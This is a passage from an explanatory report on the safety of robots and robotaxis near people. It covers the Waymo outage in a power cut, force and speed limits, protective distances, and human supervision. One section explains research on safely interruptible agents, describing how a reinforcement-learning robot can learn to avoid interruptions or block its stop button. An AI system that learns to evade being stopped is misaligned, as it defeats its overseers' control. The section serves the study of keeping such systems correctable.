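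A human answers the checks, which works while requests arrive a few at a time. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual volume and answers came late, so some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. One power cut had triggered the same cautious rule across the fleet. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure.

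Over 96% of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, up to 64 by the city's estimate. Waymo cautions that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it does not measure how many cars were stuck at dark lights.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third car to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. It admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars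 from those of the power cut, and believes that its records miss many cases.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., but reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Ending new rides does not remove cars already on the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie sent Waymo's chief executive five texts in three hours, the first about a car blocking a fire truck. At 8:24 p.m. she replied that all locations were clear and had been since before 7, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). The city could send warnings and telephone the company, and its firefighters could sometimes move a single car by hand, but it had no command that would clear all the cars.

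The event is only weak evidence against Koopman's argument that the Cruise car should have needed human permission before moving again. Suspected contact with a person is rare and usually involves one car, so staff can answer promptly, whereas a power cut makes hundreds of cars send requests about the same problem. A company that requires human approval has to plan for that peak, or give the cars a safe way to clear the junction if no answer comes.

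Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars ask less often. Both changes address the fault that occurred but may not help if the link to remote staff fails. The December power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans, which companies would test in exercises with the city and update as their fleets grow. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issue to address in the current rule-making.

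Smaller incidents followed in 2026. On 4 July, holiday gridlock in San Francisco trapped Waymo cars (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*), and the mayor then contacted the state about their part in it (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before floods on 18 November and then paused the service, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere, according to an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep driverless taxis away from large events, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company. This zone control acts before the cars arrive, so nobody has to clear them afterwards.

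### How a stop can teach a robot the wrong lesson

A robot that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But when it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job from 1 to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The same effect would be more dangerous if a robot learned to block its own stop button.

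Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. An interruption has three parts:

- the initiation function I, which indicates whether the robot should be interrupted now, for example because someone has pressed the button;
- the interruption policy, which determines what the robot does during the interruption, such as standing still;
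- the probability θ that the robot obeys.

At each step, the robot follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, where I is the initiation function, and otherwise follows its own policy. The robot is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and interruption policy, θ can be raised towards 1 on a schedule that lets its own policy become as good as the best policy for a world without further interruptions.

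Whether a robot meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the future reward from taking a certain action in a certain state. After every step, the method moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q-value of the action actually taken next)

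Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If an interruption then forces the robot to stand still, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the previous action because standing still has a low value. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action instead, so the forced action doesn't affect its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Replacing the forced action in Sarsa's target with one drawn from the robot's own policy makes it safely interruptible.

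The proof assumes that the designers have chosen the right reward. If a referee stops a safely interruptible striker for charging at a photographer, the robot does not learn from the stop that charging is bad, so its designers have to put a penalty for charging into the reward.

A more awkward condition is that θ must start below 1, so the robot sometimes ignores the button. Otherwise, a robot that halts every time it reaches a certain place may never learn what lies beyond it. The proof allows the schedule θ = 1 − c/ln t, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of presses at its millionth step, which is unacceptable for an emergency stop. A smaller c makes the robot obey more often but slows its exploration of places where people always interrupt it. If people interrupt only some of its visits to each place,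 it can explore during the others, even with a button that always works.

### When several robots learn together

Giving each robot a safely interruptible learning method does not make the group safe. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both earn rewards for going fast and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because that keeps both cars moving fast. When snow makes Adam want to slow down, he doesn't dare to use his brake, even though it still works.

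Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares a robot with the best possible policy. In a group, the best policy for one robot depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility through the learning process itself, with two conditions:

1. For some schedule of θ rising towards 1, the robots still try every action in every state infinitely often.
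2. Given the robots' current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update to a Q-value does not depend on θ.

The second condition means that a robot learns the same thing from a given experience whether or not people are interrupting the group.

Joint action learners, which observe what every robot does and keep a Q-value for each combination of actions, can meet both conditions. They need an exploration rate that falls slowly enough and a "neutral" learning rule, such as Q-learning. A rule is neutral if neither the update nor the recorded experience depends on θ once the state, joint action and Q-values are known. The proof works because the outcome does not depend on whether a robot chose its action or an interruption imposed it, once all the actions are known.

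The drawback is the size of the table. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations in every state. Interruptions can still make some situations more common than others, which can push the group towards one stable pattern of behaviour when several are possible.

Independent learners avoid the huge table by recording only their own actions, but they fail the second condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if their choices match. Two robots carrying a bench face a similar problem if they must both step left or both step right. Suppose that interruptions force the first robot left and the second right, and that the second already prefers right. When the first robot steps left, its chance of a reward is

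(ε/2) × (1 − θ),

where ε is the probability that the second robot picks an action at random to explore. With ε at 0.2, the chance is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. The first robot learns that stepping left is almost worthless. It can't tell that interruptions were holding its partner to the right.

To fix this, the robots discard the misleading experience. At the end of each step, every robot receives a signal indicating whether any robot in the group was interrupted. If one was, they all leave that step out of their learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then meet both conditions.

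Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. The later proof is compatible with this warning because it assumes that whether an interruption occurs depends on the state and the actions, but not on the outcome of the step. A team that deleted the whole recording of every kick that ended in an emergency stop would break this assumption. It would remove many of the falls from the data, so the robots would learn that kicking is safer than it is.

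Discarding steps also loses a lot of experience in a large group. If each of 100 robots is independently interrupted in 1% of its steps, at least one is interrupted in 63% of all steps, and the whole group loses the experience from those steps.

### From the proofs to physical robots

Neither paper reports tests on physical robots or in simulation. The proofs for Q-learning and for groups assume a finite number of states and actions, and that the robots can get from any state to any other. The group results also assume that every robot knows the full state of the system. These assumptions don't hold for a humanoid, because its joints move through a continuous range, its cameras miss things, and it can't return to its earlier state after breaking a knee. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural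 networks to later work and warn that a network may learn too much from the states that interruptions push the robots into.

A simpler precaution for a public event is to switch off learning until the event is over. A robot whose program doesn't change during a match can't learn to avoid the referee while it plays. It can still learn this later if the team trains the robots on recordings of the match. The recordings should therefore mark every step at which any robot in the group was under a stop, including in the data of robots that kept playing.

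## How are force, speed and distance limited near people?

An emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and the signal arrives in time. Limits on force, speed and distance work even if nobody reacts. A robot with weak motors can't crush a hand, and a robot behind a solid fence can't kick a child on the other side, even if the robot's program has crashed and its supervisor is watching another robot.

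### Which limits can a software update change?

A motor's torque, or turning force, rises with the current through it, and its top speed rises with the voltage. A gearbox can raise either torque or speed by lowering the other. The hardware therefore limits a joint's torque and speed, and a program can set lower limits.

| Limit | What it restricts | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of motors and gears | Greatest force and speed of a joint | Someone with tools |
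| Battery voltage | Top speed of the motors | Someone who fits another battery |
| Total mass | Force of a collision or fall | Someone who adds parts or a load |
| Soft covering | Pressure on the skin | Wear, or someone who removes it |
| Fence or empty strip of floor | Whether contact can happen at all | Someone who opens the gate or steps over the line |
| Torque or speed setting | Force and speed in normal running | A software update or a mistyped number |
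| Virtual boundary | Where the robot may go | A software update or a wrong estimate of position |

A torque limit mainly restricts how hard a robot can press. If a shoulder joint can produce 20 newton-metres, a hand half a metre away can push with 40 newtons, about the weight of four kilograms. The same arm can hit much harder than it can push, because the motor builds up energy over the whole swing and the blow releases it in a few hundredths of a second. Protecting people from blows therefore also requires limits on mass and speed.

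Software limits are common even in factories. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, notes that users can normally adjust a robot's safety limits, except on miniature robots that are safe by design. It requires that nobody can switch the limits off or change them in a way that creates a hazard. It also distinguishes safety functions, which need a control architecture with a specified level of reliability, from ordinary settings. Anyone measuring the robot's force must switch the ordinary settings off or assume the worst case.

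By that standard, a speed limit stored on a humanoid's main computer offers little protection if that computer is not safety hardware, as is the case with the G1. A software limit is also open to common-cause failure, since one bad update could raise the top speed of every robot in a show. It is safer to set a fixed maximum speed in the motors or a separate safety controller and let operators adjust the speed only below it.

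### How fast may a robot be moving when it touches someone?

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, describes four ways for people and industrial robots to share a workspace. One of them, power and force limiting, allows contact with a moving robot if the contact stays below a limit set for each part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the permitted speed step by step.

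The model reduces the robot and the struck part of the body to two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. When the robot arrives at speed v, the spring shortens, the robot slows down and the person starts to move. The force peaks at the moment when both are moving at the same speed. By then, the energy that has gone into the spring is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

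1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F / √(μk)

Take a 35-kilogram humanoid that walks into an adult's chest. DGUV's table, which ISO/TS 15066 took over, allows 140 newtons on the chest when the robot clamps a person and twice that, 280 newtons, in a brief impact. The chest's stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre, and the specification gives it an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The reduced mass is then 40 × 35 / 75 = 18.7 kilograms, and the permitted speed is

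280 / √(18.7 × 25,000) ≈ 0.41 metres a second.

That is about a quarter of a brisk walking pace. The chest compresses by about 11 millimetres, and the spring absorbs 1.6 joules. At 1.5 metres a second, the same model predicts a force of about 1,000 newtons, nearly four times the limit.

The answer depends on who or what the robot hits, and on how much of the robot takes part in the collision:

| Case | Values that differ | Permitted speed |
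|---|---|---|
| Adult chest, free to move | None | 0.41 m/s |
| Half the robot's mass counted | Robot 17.5 kg | 0.51 m/s |
| Adult with their back to a wall | Person can't recoil | 0.30 m/s |
| Shin of a standing adult | 260 N, 60 N/mm, 75 kg | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest hit by a very light robot | Robot 1.2 kg | 1.6 m/s |

The second row follows ISO/TS 15066, which counts half of a robot's moving mass plus its load. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this simplified calculation was often too cautious but did not account for some dangerous effects in certain poses. It suits an arm on a fixed base better than a walking robot, whose whole body adds to the impact, so 0.41 is the safer figure for a humanoid.

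A person against a wall can't move back, so they have to absorb all the robot's energy. Zanella and colleagues point out that the collision model in ISO/TS 15066 does not treat this case separately, and they recommend the stricter calculation. The robot must also stop pushing after the first impact, because the 140-newton limit applies to lasting pressure.

Soft coverings help by spreading the force over more skin and acting as a second spring. A foam cover as stiff as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the permitted speed from 0.41 to 0.58 metres a second. The foam would have to be well over 11 millimetres thick to avoid being squashed flat before the force reached its limit.

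A padded robot still needs a force limit. DGUV warns that a soft impact can overload deeper tissue or knock somebody over. A hard fingertip can exceed the pressure limit while its force is still well within the force limit. For a brief impact on the breastbone, the pressure limit is 240 newtons per square centimetre. A fingertip that touches half a square centimetre reaches it at 120 newtons, well below the general force limit of 280 newtons.

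### How well founded are the force limits?

A contact within the limits can still hurt. The force limits came from a review of 180 publications and were meant to prevent even slight injuries. The pressure limits came from tests in which 100 volunteers reported the onset of pain. DGUV set each pressure limit at the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below it.

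Later experiments suggest that people feel pain well below the force limits too. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report studies in which a padded weight on a pendulum struck volunteers, who wore sleep masks and headphones so that they could not brace themselves. The researchers increased the speed in small steps until the volunteer said "stop" at the first slight pain.

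On the breastbone, half of the 39 volunteers had said "stop" by 68 newtons, and the most tolerant did so at about 240, below the 280 newtons in the existing table. Behrens and Pliske propose 110 newtons instead, again using the third quartile. With that limit, the permitted speed for the 35-kilogram robot falls from 0.41 to 0.16 metres a second.

The stiffness value agrees better with newer results. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) used data from the same studies and found a stiffness of 25.6 newtons per millimetre at the breastbone, close to the 25 in the older table. The chest muscle was much softer, at 9.0 newtons per millimetre. With the proposed limit of 120 newtons for that muscle, the permitted speed is about 0.29 metres a second.

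Pain begins well before injury, so this evidence does not show that 280 newtons would injure a healthy adult. The choice between the limits depends partly on how much pain people should have to tolerate. Spectators, unlike factory workers, have not been trained to work beside the robot, so the lower, pain-based limit is more appropriate at a public show.

### What did ISO 10218 take over?

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robots together with their tools, loads and surroundings. Its annex on calculating the distance between people and moving robots is normative, so it is part of the requirements. The annex with the contact limits is informative, so it offers guidance, but the main text does set requirements for power and force limiting.

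ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot". It now describes only applications as collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife. A similar rule would make sense for humanoids, since a G1 that performs kicks needs different precautions from one that stands still and waves.

Part 1, which covers the robot itself, now sorts robots into two classes and explains how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot, according to ANSI, the American standards body. ELE Times describes allowances for robots that weigh under 10 kilograms, move at less than 0.25 metres a second and exert less than 50 newtons. A 35-kilogram humanoid would be too heavy for these allowances, and too fast at a normal walking pace.

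The larger problem is that ISO 10218 does not cover public shows. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict access, on the assumption that the people inside are working adults. It explicitly excludes service robots that the public can access, and it does not cover the hazards of moving a robot arm around on a mobile platform.

Applying the contact model to a walking robot is therefore an extrapolation. Unlike an arm on a fixed base, a humanoid can fall on the person it hits, and it may keep stepping forwards after contact to regain its balance. Its limbs also move faster than its body, so a robot standing on the spot can still kick a child. If three kilograms of the leg's mass contributed to the impact, the model would allow the foot about 1.1 metres a second against an adult's chest. A speed limit for a performing humanoid has to cover its hands and feet as well as its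 walking.

Applying the formula to children is a further extrapolation, because its force limit and stiffness are those of an adult and the volunteer studies tested people of working age. Replacing only the adult chest's mass with that of a 20-kilogram child raises the permitted speed from 0.41 to 0.50 metres a second, because a lighter body is pushed away more easily. This does not justify letting robots hit children faster than adults. A small child thrown backwards may also hit their head on the floor.

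A robot hand at the height of an adult's chest may be level with a child's face, where the table allows only 65 newtons and gives no higher limit for brief impacts. DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with the head. That is hard with a robot that swings its arms among children, so it is safer to keep children out of its reach.

### How far away should spectators stand?

A protective distance is the gap a robot needs to stop before it reaches anyone. It has to include how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, how far it travels while braking and how far a person may move in the meantime.

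Suppose a humanoid is running at 5 metres a second when a spectator steps onto the track and walks towards it. Its sensors and radio link delay braking by 0.3 seconds, in which it covers 1.5 metres. It then brakes at 2 metres a second squared and needs another 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres to stop. The robot therefore travels about 7.8 metres in 2.8 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 4.5 metres in that time, so the two have to be at least 12.2 metres apart when the robot's sensors detect the danger.

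A child running towards the robot at 3 metres a second would raise the total to about 16 metres. Engineers also add allowances for errors in the measured positions and for the reach of arms and legs. The calculation assumes that the robot stays upright, but a humanoid that brakes hard from a run may well fall.

The distance falls quickly as the robot slows because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The total distance is about 4.8 metres at 2.5 metres a second and about one metre at 0.4 metres a second. This is why ISO/TS 15066 also includes speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows down as people approach and stops if they come too close.

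Robot contests publish much shorter distances, but for much smaller robots. The Light class rules of ROBO-ONE (2026), a Japanese fighting contest for two-legged robots, require a clear strip of 30 centimetres around the ring. Competitors may not approach it without the referee's permission. *Robot Battle Arena*, the rules of a fighting event for students, places a 3.6-metre-square arena inside a 4.8-metre-square safety zone, which leaves at most 60 centimetres on each side.

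These strips can't serve as a model for a humanoid race. A 1.5-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second has 0.75 joules of kinetic energy, whereas a 35-kilogram robot running at 5 metres a second has about 440. The distance between the runners and the public at Beijing's humanoid races does not seem to be published, so outsiders can't compare it with the 12 metres calculated here.

Few venues have 12 metres to spare on both sides of a running track. A solid barrier needs less space because it stops both spectators and robots from crossing, but it must be strong enough to withstand a robot's impact. Tape or a row of light posts marks where people should stand but would not stop a humanoid that veered off course at full speed.

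### Why is falling a separate hazard?

A robot that is standing still can hurt someone by falling. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram humanoid drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases 35 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 240 joules. The contact model's limit for an adult chest was 1.6 joules, about 150 times less. Much of the energy would go into the floor and the robot's frame, so the ratio does not predict an injury, but it shows that limiting walking speed does not protect people from a fall.

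The safe distance from a robot also depends on how it falls. If a 1.3-metre robot topples stiffly, like a pole, its head hits the ground at about 6 metres a second. It can strike anyone within 1.3 metres in the direction of the fall, and further away if it was walking. A spectator who stands a metre from a motionless robot is therefore too close, even though that distance satisfies the stopping calculation.

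The German company Neura Robotics tries to make its two-legged 4NE1 robot, which weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms), fall within a small area. If a knee joint, say, stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance, according to the company's founder, David Reger. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, Mint reported. This is the manufacturer's description, not a test result, but the principle is sound because a robot that folds at the knees and hips lands close to its feet, and its joints can absorb some of the energy on the way down.

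A robot can collapse in a controlled way only if its joints still resist movement after a fault. If it loses all power, its program can no longer guide the fall, but designers can make the motors resist turning without a battery, for example by connecting their windings so that movement generates a braking current. Even then, a person who tries to catch the robot will be underneath it, so staff need to know to step back despite the instinct to save an expensive machine.

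Other makers use wheels instead of legs. The American company Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told reporters that the robot "will not fall", although any robot falls over if it tips far enough. A humanoid with its centre of mass 0.7 metres up and 10 centimetres behind its toes tips over once it leans forward more than about 8 degrees. A wheeled robot with its centre of mass 0.4 metres up and 30 centimetres from the edge of its base can lean about 37 degrees. A heavy load at the end of a long arm would reduce that angle.

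Sárosi found in his review that humanoid safety researchers also study joints that yield on contact and control programs that cope with failed parts. A robot that combined these with a soft outer shell would be less dangerous to fall against, but it would still be unwise to let a child stand under it.

### What do competition rules limit?

Competitions for small robots have some of the clearest published limits on power. RoboCupJunior, an international contest for students aged 14 to 19, bans mains electricity and allows at most 48 volts of direct current or 25 volts of alternating current. Inspectors must be able to measure the voltage easily. The rules also forbid sharp edges and pinch points and require an emergency stop. Motors and other moving parts must suit the robot's size. Teams have to report potentially dangerous behaviour at least two weeks before an event.

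The voltage cap reduces the risk of electric shock but does little to limit force. Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so a 48-volt battery that delivers 50 amperes supplies 2,400 watts. The right gearbox can turn that into a very strong, slow push. The requirement that motors suit the robot's size helps limit force, but it depends on an inspector's judgement.

*Robot Battle Arena* limits each robot to 1.5 kilograms, 24 volts and 6 bar of air pressure. It requires every robot to carry at least one remote-controlled weapon but forbids projectiles, fire, water and gas. Like a voltage cap, the pressure cap does not limit force by itself, because force also depends on the size of the piston. At 6 bar, a piston two centimetres across pushes with about 190 newtons, more than DGUV's table allows for clamping an adult's chest. The weight cap does more to protect people, because it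 is easy to check and restricts the energy of every collision and fall.

ROBO-ONE limits robots in its Light class to 1.2 kilograms, or 1.5 if they fight autonomously. It forbids blades and parts that rotate at high speed. Commercial models certified by the organisers may be somewhat heavier, but each joint motor must have a torque below 20 kilogram-force centimetres, or about 2 newton-metres. At 20 centimetres from the joint, that is a push of about 10 newtons, which a child could easily resist.

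ROBO-ONE also requires an autonomous robot that leaves the ring to switch off the torque in its motors, whatever the referee has said. This works well for a robot of one or two kilograms dropping to the floor beside the ring, but it would be dangerous for an 80-kilogram humanoid that stepped over a touchline beside a row of spectators. A heavy robot should stop in a balanced position or sink within its own footprint, and the touchline should be far enough from the crowd to leave room for either.

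### Do limits remove the ability that a contest tests?

A humanoid that obeyed the contact limit of 0.41 metres a second would take about four minutes to finish a 100-metre sprint, and it could not fight or shoot hard at goal. Engineers might reasonably object that such a contest would no longer test what they had built. Zanella and colleagues make the same point about factories, where a robot that is never switched on would trivially meet the safety standards.

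Separating people from robots is the best approach. Robots need contact limits only where they can touch people, so a closed arena allows much higher speeds and forces. Industry already does this with humanoids. Robots made by Agility, an American manufacturer, work in an auto-parts factory inside a cage of transparent plastic. A transparent wall would also let an audience watch robots fight or sprint at full power.

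Some caps can improve a contest. If every robot has to stay below the same weight, teams compete on balance, vision and tactics, and no team gains an advantage by making its robot more dangerous. But a 1.2-kilogram fighting robot can't show whether an adult-sized humanoid can recover from a stumble, because a heavier body needs much stronger joints. A heavier body also does more damage when it falls, so events that test large humanoids need barriers as well as caps.

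A barrier protects only the people outside it. Referees and engineers have to go in when a robot falls or a battery comes loose, which is when the robot's behaviour is hardest to predict. A switch on the gate can trigger a protective stop as soon as somebody opens the gate. If the robot then has to move, for example to stand up, while a person is inside, a separate safety controller should hold it to a low speed and torque until everyone has left and the gate is shut.

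Barriers are less useful in restaurants and shopping centres, where the organisers want people to meet the robots. Limits on a robot's abilities are easier to accept there, because a waiter or a guide doesn't need to sprint. Brad Porter, the founder of the robot maker Cobot, told reporters that his company's wheeled machines move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip. Even walking speed is several times the 0.41 metres a second calculated for a 35-kilogram robot, so such a machine would still have to slow down before it came within reach of a guest. A robot that also performs high kicks should do so behind a barrier.

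## How many robots can one person supervise?

Barriers and speed limits make a supervisor's mistakes less harmful, but somebody still has to watch the robots, and few organisers will pay for one supervisor per robot. How many robots one person can supervise depends on how often each robot needs attention and for how long.

A robot's neglect time is how long it can work alone before it needs help. The interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on each intervention. These two times give an estimate of the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can supervise:

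fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot waiter can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. During those 60 seconds the supervisor can help six other waiters, so the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7.

Both times are easy to misjudge. The interaction time must include the time the supervisor spends finding the right robot and working out what has happened. If that adds 5 seconds, the fan-out falls from seven to five. The neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. A robot waiter that manages alone for a minute in a quiet restaurant may manage only 20 seconds at a children's party, which cuts the fan-out to three. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) that the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that no single number suits every group.

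### What does the average hide?

Seven robot waiters keep the supervisor constantly busy, because seven 10-second interventions fill the 70-second cycle. This works only if the robots need help one at a time. If three need it at once, the second waits 10 seconds and the third waits 20. A robot waiter stuck in a corner can wait 20 seconds, but a humanoid running off course at 2 metres a second would cover 40 metres in that time.

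Real requests come at irregular times. If they arrive at random and the interventions vary in length around the same averages, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 16 seconds with seven robots, even though the supervisor is idle almost a fifth of the time. With four robots, the average wait is about 5 seconds and the supervisor is idle nearly half the time. An organiser who adds robots because the supervisor is often idle may be removing the spare time that keeps waits short.

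Even this calculation is too optimistic when the requests have a common cause, as when the San Francisco power cut made Waymo's cars send confirmation requests all at once. There then have to be enough supervisors for the busiest few minutes, not just the average hour.

### One commander and about 100 robots

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, argues that one person giving commands one at a time can't choose routes, resolve collisions and restore radio links for every aircraft in a team before the situation changes. The largest field study of the problem therefore let the commander direct groups of robots instead of individual robots.

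*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied a swarm of small drones and wheeled rovers in the OFFSET programme of DARPA, the American military research agency. In November 2021 the swarm searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, for tags that stood for bombs, hostile fighters and other objects. From a building out of sight of the vehicles, the commander followed them on a virtual map through a headset.

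The commander mostly chose tactics, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable vehicles nearby, which then planned their own routes. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. One morning, the opening plan contained eight tactics for 91 physical vehicles, so the commander's job was closer to managing eight groups than 91 robots.

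The researchers measured the commanders' workload during twelve shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, a program combined these measurements into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

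The commander's workload score reached overload in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%. The share rose to 16% during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the commander hurried to get as many vehicles moving as possible. The longest overload lasted four and a quarter minutes and came the next day, while the radio network and the software kept failing. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 such robots.

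The 3% is a rough figure. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, a large part of watching a swarm, from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Stress also distorted the scores, because the program apparently counted a racing heart as physical effort. The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On the main days with a single commander, the team had 81 to 93 physical vehicles ready. It put 140 in the launch area on the last day, but two commanders shared the work.

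The commanders' accounts are more informative about safety than the averages. One commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger nearby staff. The same commander described giving orders while the positions on the map were at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." On a windy day, some drones began falling almost as soon as they launched. The commander was not receiving data from the vehicles at the time and began recalling drones of that model only about six minutes after the launch.

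### How far do these results apply to public events?

Both commanders had helped build the system and worked on the project for four years. Other team members watched for danger in the field and changed batteries, and visitors stood in designated areas. A robot show in a shopping centre, by contrast, may have one newly hired operator and no barrier. The operator whose robot kicked out a girl's teeth at the museum in Xiangyang was still in training.

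The study also measured the strain on the commander, but not how quickly the commander would have noticed a robot heading for a child. It supports the claim that one trained person can direct a large group of robots that avoid collisions by themselves, but it doesn't show that one person could protect a crowd from 100 humanoids. Adams told the Corvallis Advocate, in *OSU Research*, that the work was a first step towards getting more data and not "a final solution".

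Hunt and colleagues tested a narrower skill, noticing a missing drone, on 34 people with no special training. Each person watched seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the number of drones changed by two or four between clips, but it fell when the number rose by eight or more and improved when the number dropped by eight or more. After a small decrease, people tended to report more effort than those who had been watching the smaller number all along.

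The experiment was small, and naming a colour is much easier than judging whether a humanoid is about to fall. But it suggests that if one supervisor at an event takes a break, the others should not suddenly have to take over all of that person's robots. Some of the robots should stop until the supervisor returns.

### How do supervisors fail?

A supervisor can fail with only one robot to watch. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and brake if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it. The board also blamed Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine nearly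 always works without help.

People also trust machines that have just failed. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and the researchers then staged a fire alarm with smoke. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide them badly. They were evacuees, not supervisors, but a supervisor who trusts a robot this much may press the stop button too late.

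Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. It can make a supervisor miss a danger because no alarm has sounded, or follow the machine's advice even when plainly visible evidence contradicts it.

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to take over. Suppose it takes one second to notice an alert, two to find the robot on the screen, three to understand what it is doing and one to give a command. In those seven seconds, a robot walking at 1.5 metres a second covers more than 10 metres. A kick is over before the supervisor has found the robot. Better screens can shorten the search, but the supervisor still needs time to understand an unfamiliar scene.

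After an accident, the supervisor is also the easiest person to blame. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the crash in Tempe, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road. An event supervisor with twenty robots and a delayed video feed might have neither, yet the record would show only that nobody pressed the button. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

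### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

The law often relies on human supervision without evidence that it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. They concern programs that help officials decide, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family. He sorted them by what they ask of people:

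- Twenty restrict decisions that a program makes entirely by itself.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the program.
- Seven demand "meaningful" human involvement.

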